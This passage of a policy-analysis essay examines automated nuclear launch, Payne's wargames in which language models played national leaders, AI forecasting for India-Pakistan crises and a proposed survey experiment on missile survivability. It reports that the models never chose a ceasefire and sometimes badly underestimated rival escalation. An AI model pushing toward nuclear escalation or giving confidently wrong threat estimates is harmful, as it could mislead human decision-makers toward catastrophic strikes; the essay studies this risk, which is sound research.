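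The argument for automating a threat is that it might make a rival back down without a fight. Schwartz and Horowitz's objections include technical failure, hacking and the lack of real nuclear wars to train a system on. They also cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report it to his superiors. An automated system might not have had a person in place to make that judgment.

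The study compares its scenario to Pakistan's strategy in the 1999 war with India, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. If Pakistan had used a system with the same trigger as the one in the experiment, it could have launched a nuclear weapon in response to India's stray BrahMos missile in 2022. The threat would also be harder to believe in South Asia, because India could not easily check that the system was switched on, whereas the British participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed it.

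Fear of losing command may be a stronger reason to automate. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs nuclear wargames with human players, said in Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* that players who feared their command system would break down totally often wanted to fully automate launch. Another strike like the one on Nur Khan could cause the same fear in Pakistan.

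### From invented states to India and Pakistan

Models in Payne's game could stop fighting and propose a ceasefire. Payne classed this option as a concession, and no model ever chose it. India and Pakistan stopped firing on 10 May 2025, partly because the United States had spoken to both, and neither admitted conceding anything. The game had no mediator and no way to agree on a joint ceasefire, so it probably overstates how hard such a crisis is to stop.

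It also left out voters, television channels and opposition parties, which could make escalation more or less likely. Public anger after a terrorist attack pushes Indian leaders to respond forcefully, but a government that controls the news can declare victory and stop.

Payne's models acted as leaders, but armed forces mostly want AI for analysis. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also expects AI's main effect to be on how people think about escalation.

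For this use, the models' forecasts are more relevant than their choices. Payne ranked the options on a scale where a limited nuclear strike scored 450 and full nuclear war scored 1,000. Depending on the model, 51 to 66 per cent of forecasts were within 50 points of what the rival did, and 6 to 11 per cent were at least 200 points too low. Some of the worst misses came when a previously restrained rival suddenly escalated near a deadline. An Indian model trained on Pakistan's past behaviour could fail the same way. But Payne's models were predicting other models, which may be easier or harder to predict than generals.

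A bad forecast could also be more dangerous than a bad recommendation. Officers would almost certainly question a program's recommendation to launch a nuclear weapon, but they might not question an estimate that put the chance of a Pakistani attack at 30 per cent when it should have been 5. The experiments with West Point cadets and Israeli personnel suggest that officers would not accept such output blindly, but they involved identifying and striking conventional targets. Neither those experiments nor the British surveys included Indian or Pakistani participants.

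### An experiment that varies the weapons

None of these studies varied accuracy, penetrability or survivability. Payne described one state's accuracy and survivability as "high" and the other's as "moderate" in every game. In one of Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, conventional strikes had destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal, but that fraction did not vary.

Schneider's wargames come closest to testing the security of command systems, because some teams could exploit a cyber vulnerability in the rival's nuclear command. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, 11 to 21 per cent of these teams launched a nuclear attack in one scenario. This result does not show how teams would respond to better missiles or better-hidden launchers.

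In a new experiment, participants could advise Pakistan's leaders after an Indian strike on an air base. Pakistan would have 60 launchers with one missile each. Some participants would read that India can find and destroy 50 per cent of exposed launchers, and others 90 per cent. Half the participants would read that 30 of the launchers are safe in tunnels. Either 20 or 80 per cent of surviving missiles could get through India's defences. The table shows how many missiles would reach their targets on average if India struck first.

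| India's ability and Pakistan's protection | 20% get through | 80% get through |
|---|---|---|
| India destroys 50%, no tunnels | 6 | 24 |
| India destroys 90%, no tunnels | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| India destroys 50%, 30 launchers in tunnels | 9 | 36 |
| India destroys 90%, 30 launchers in tunnels | 6.6 | 26.4 |

Participants would estimate the chance of an Indian nuclear attack, then choose whether to wait, disperse the launchers, let local commanders launch, threaten nuclear use or fire. If Schelling's model is right, advisers should be most willing to fire early when only 1.2 missiles would get through. The experiment could also separate the effect of the surviving force's size from the effect of how the weapons are described. When only 20 per cent of missiles get through, Pakistan can retaliate with about six missiles in both the first and last rows, although India's targeting is far better in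 the last. If participants still gave more alarmed answers in the last row, they would be reacting more to the description of India's targeting than to the likely loss.

Half the participants would read that the figures came from AI, and the other half that they came from human analysts. This would separate the effect of AI from the effect of the capability itself. Most arguments about military AI do not distinguish the two effects.

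If each participant saw one version, the experiment would need about 700 people to detect a rise from 30 to 40 per cent in the share choosing a nuclear option. Researchers could not easily recruit that many officers, but they would need fewer if they showed each person several versions, as Schwartz and Horowitz did with the MPs. They could also put the same questions to language models in English, Hindi and Urdu to see whether the models' answers resemble people's. Serving officers might not get permission to take part, but retired officers have already discussed the 2025 crisis with researchers and could do the same experiment from the Indian side.
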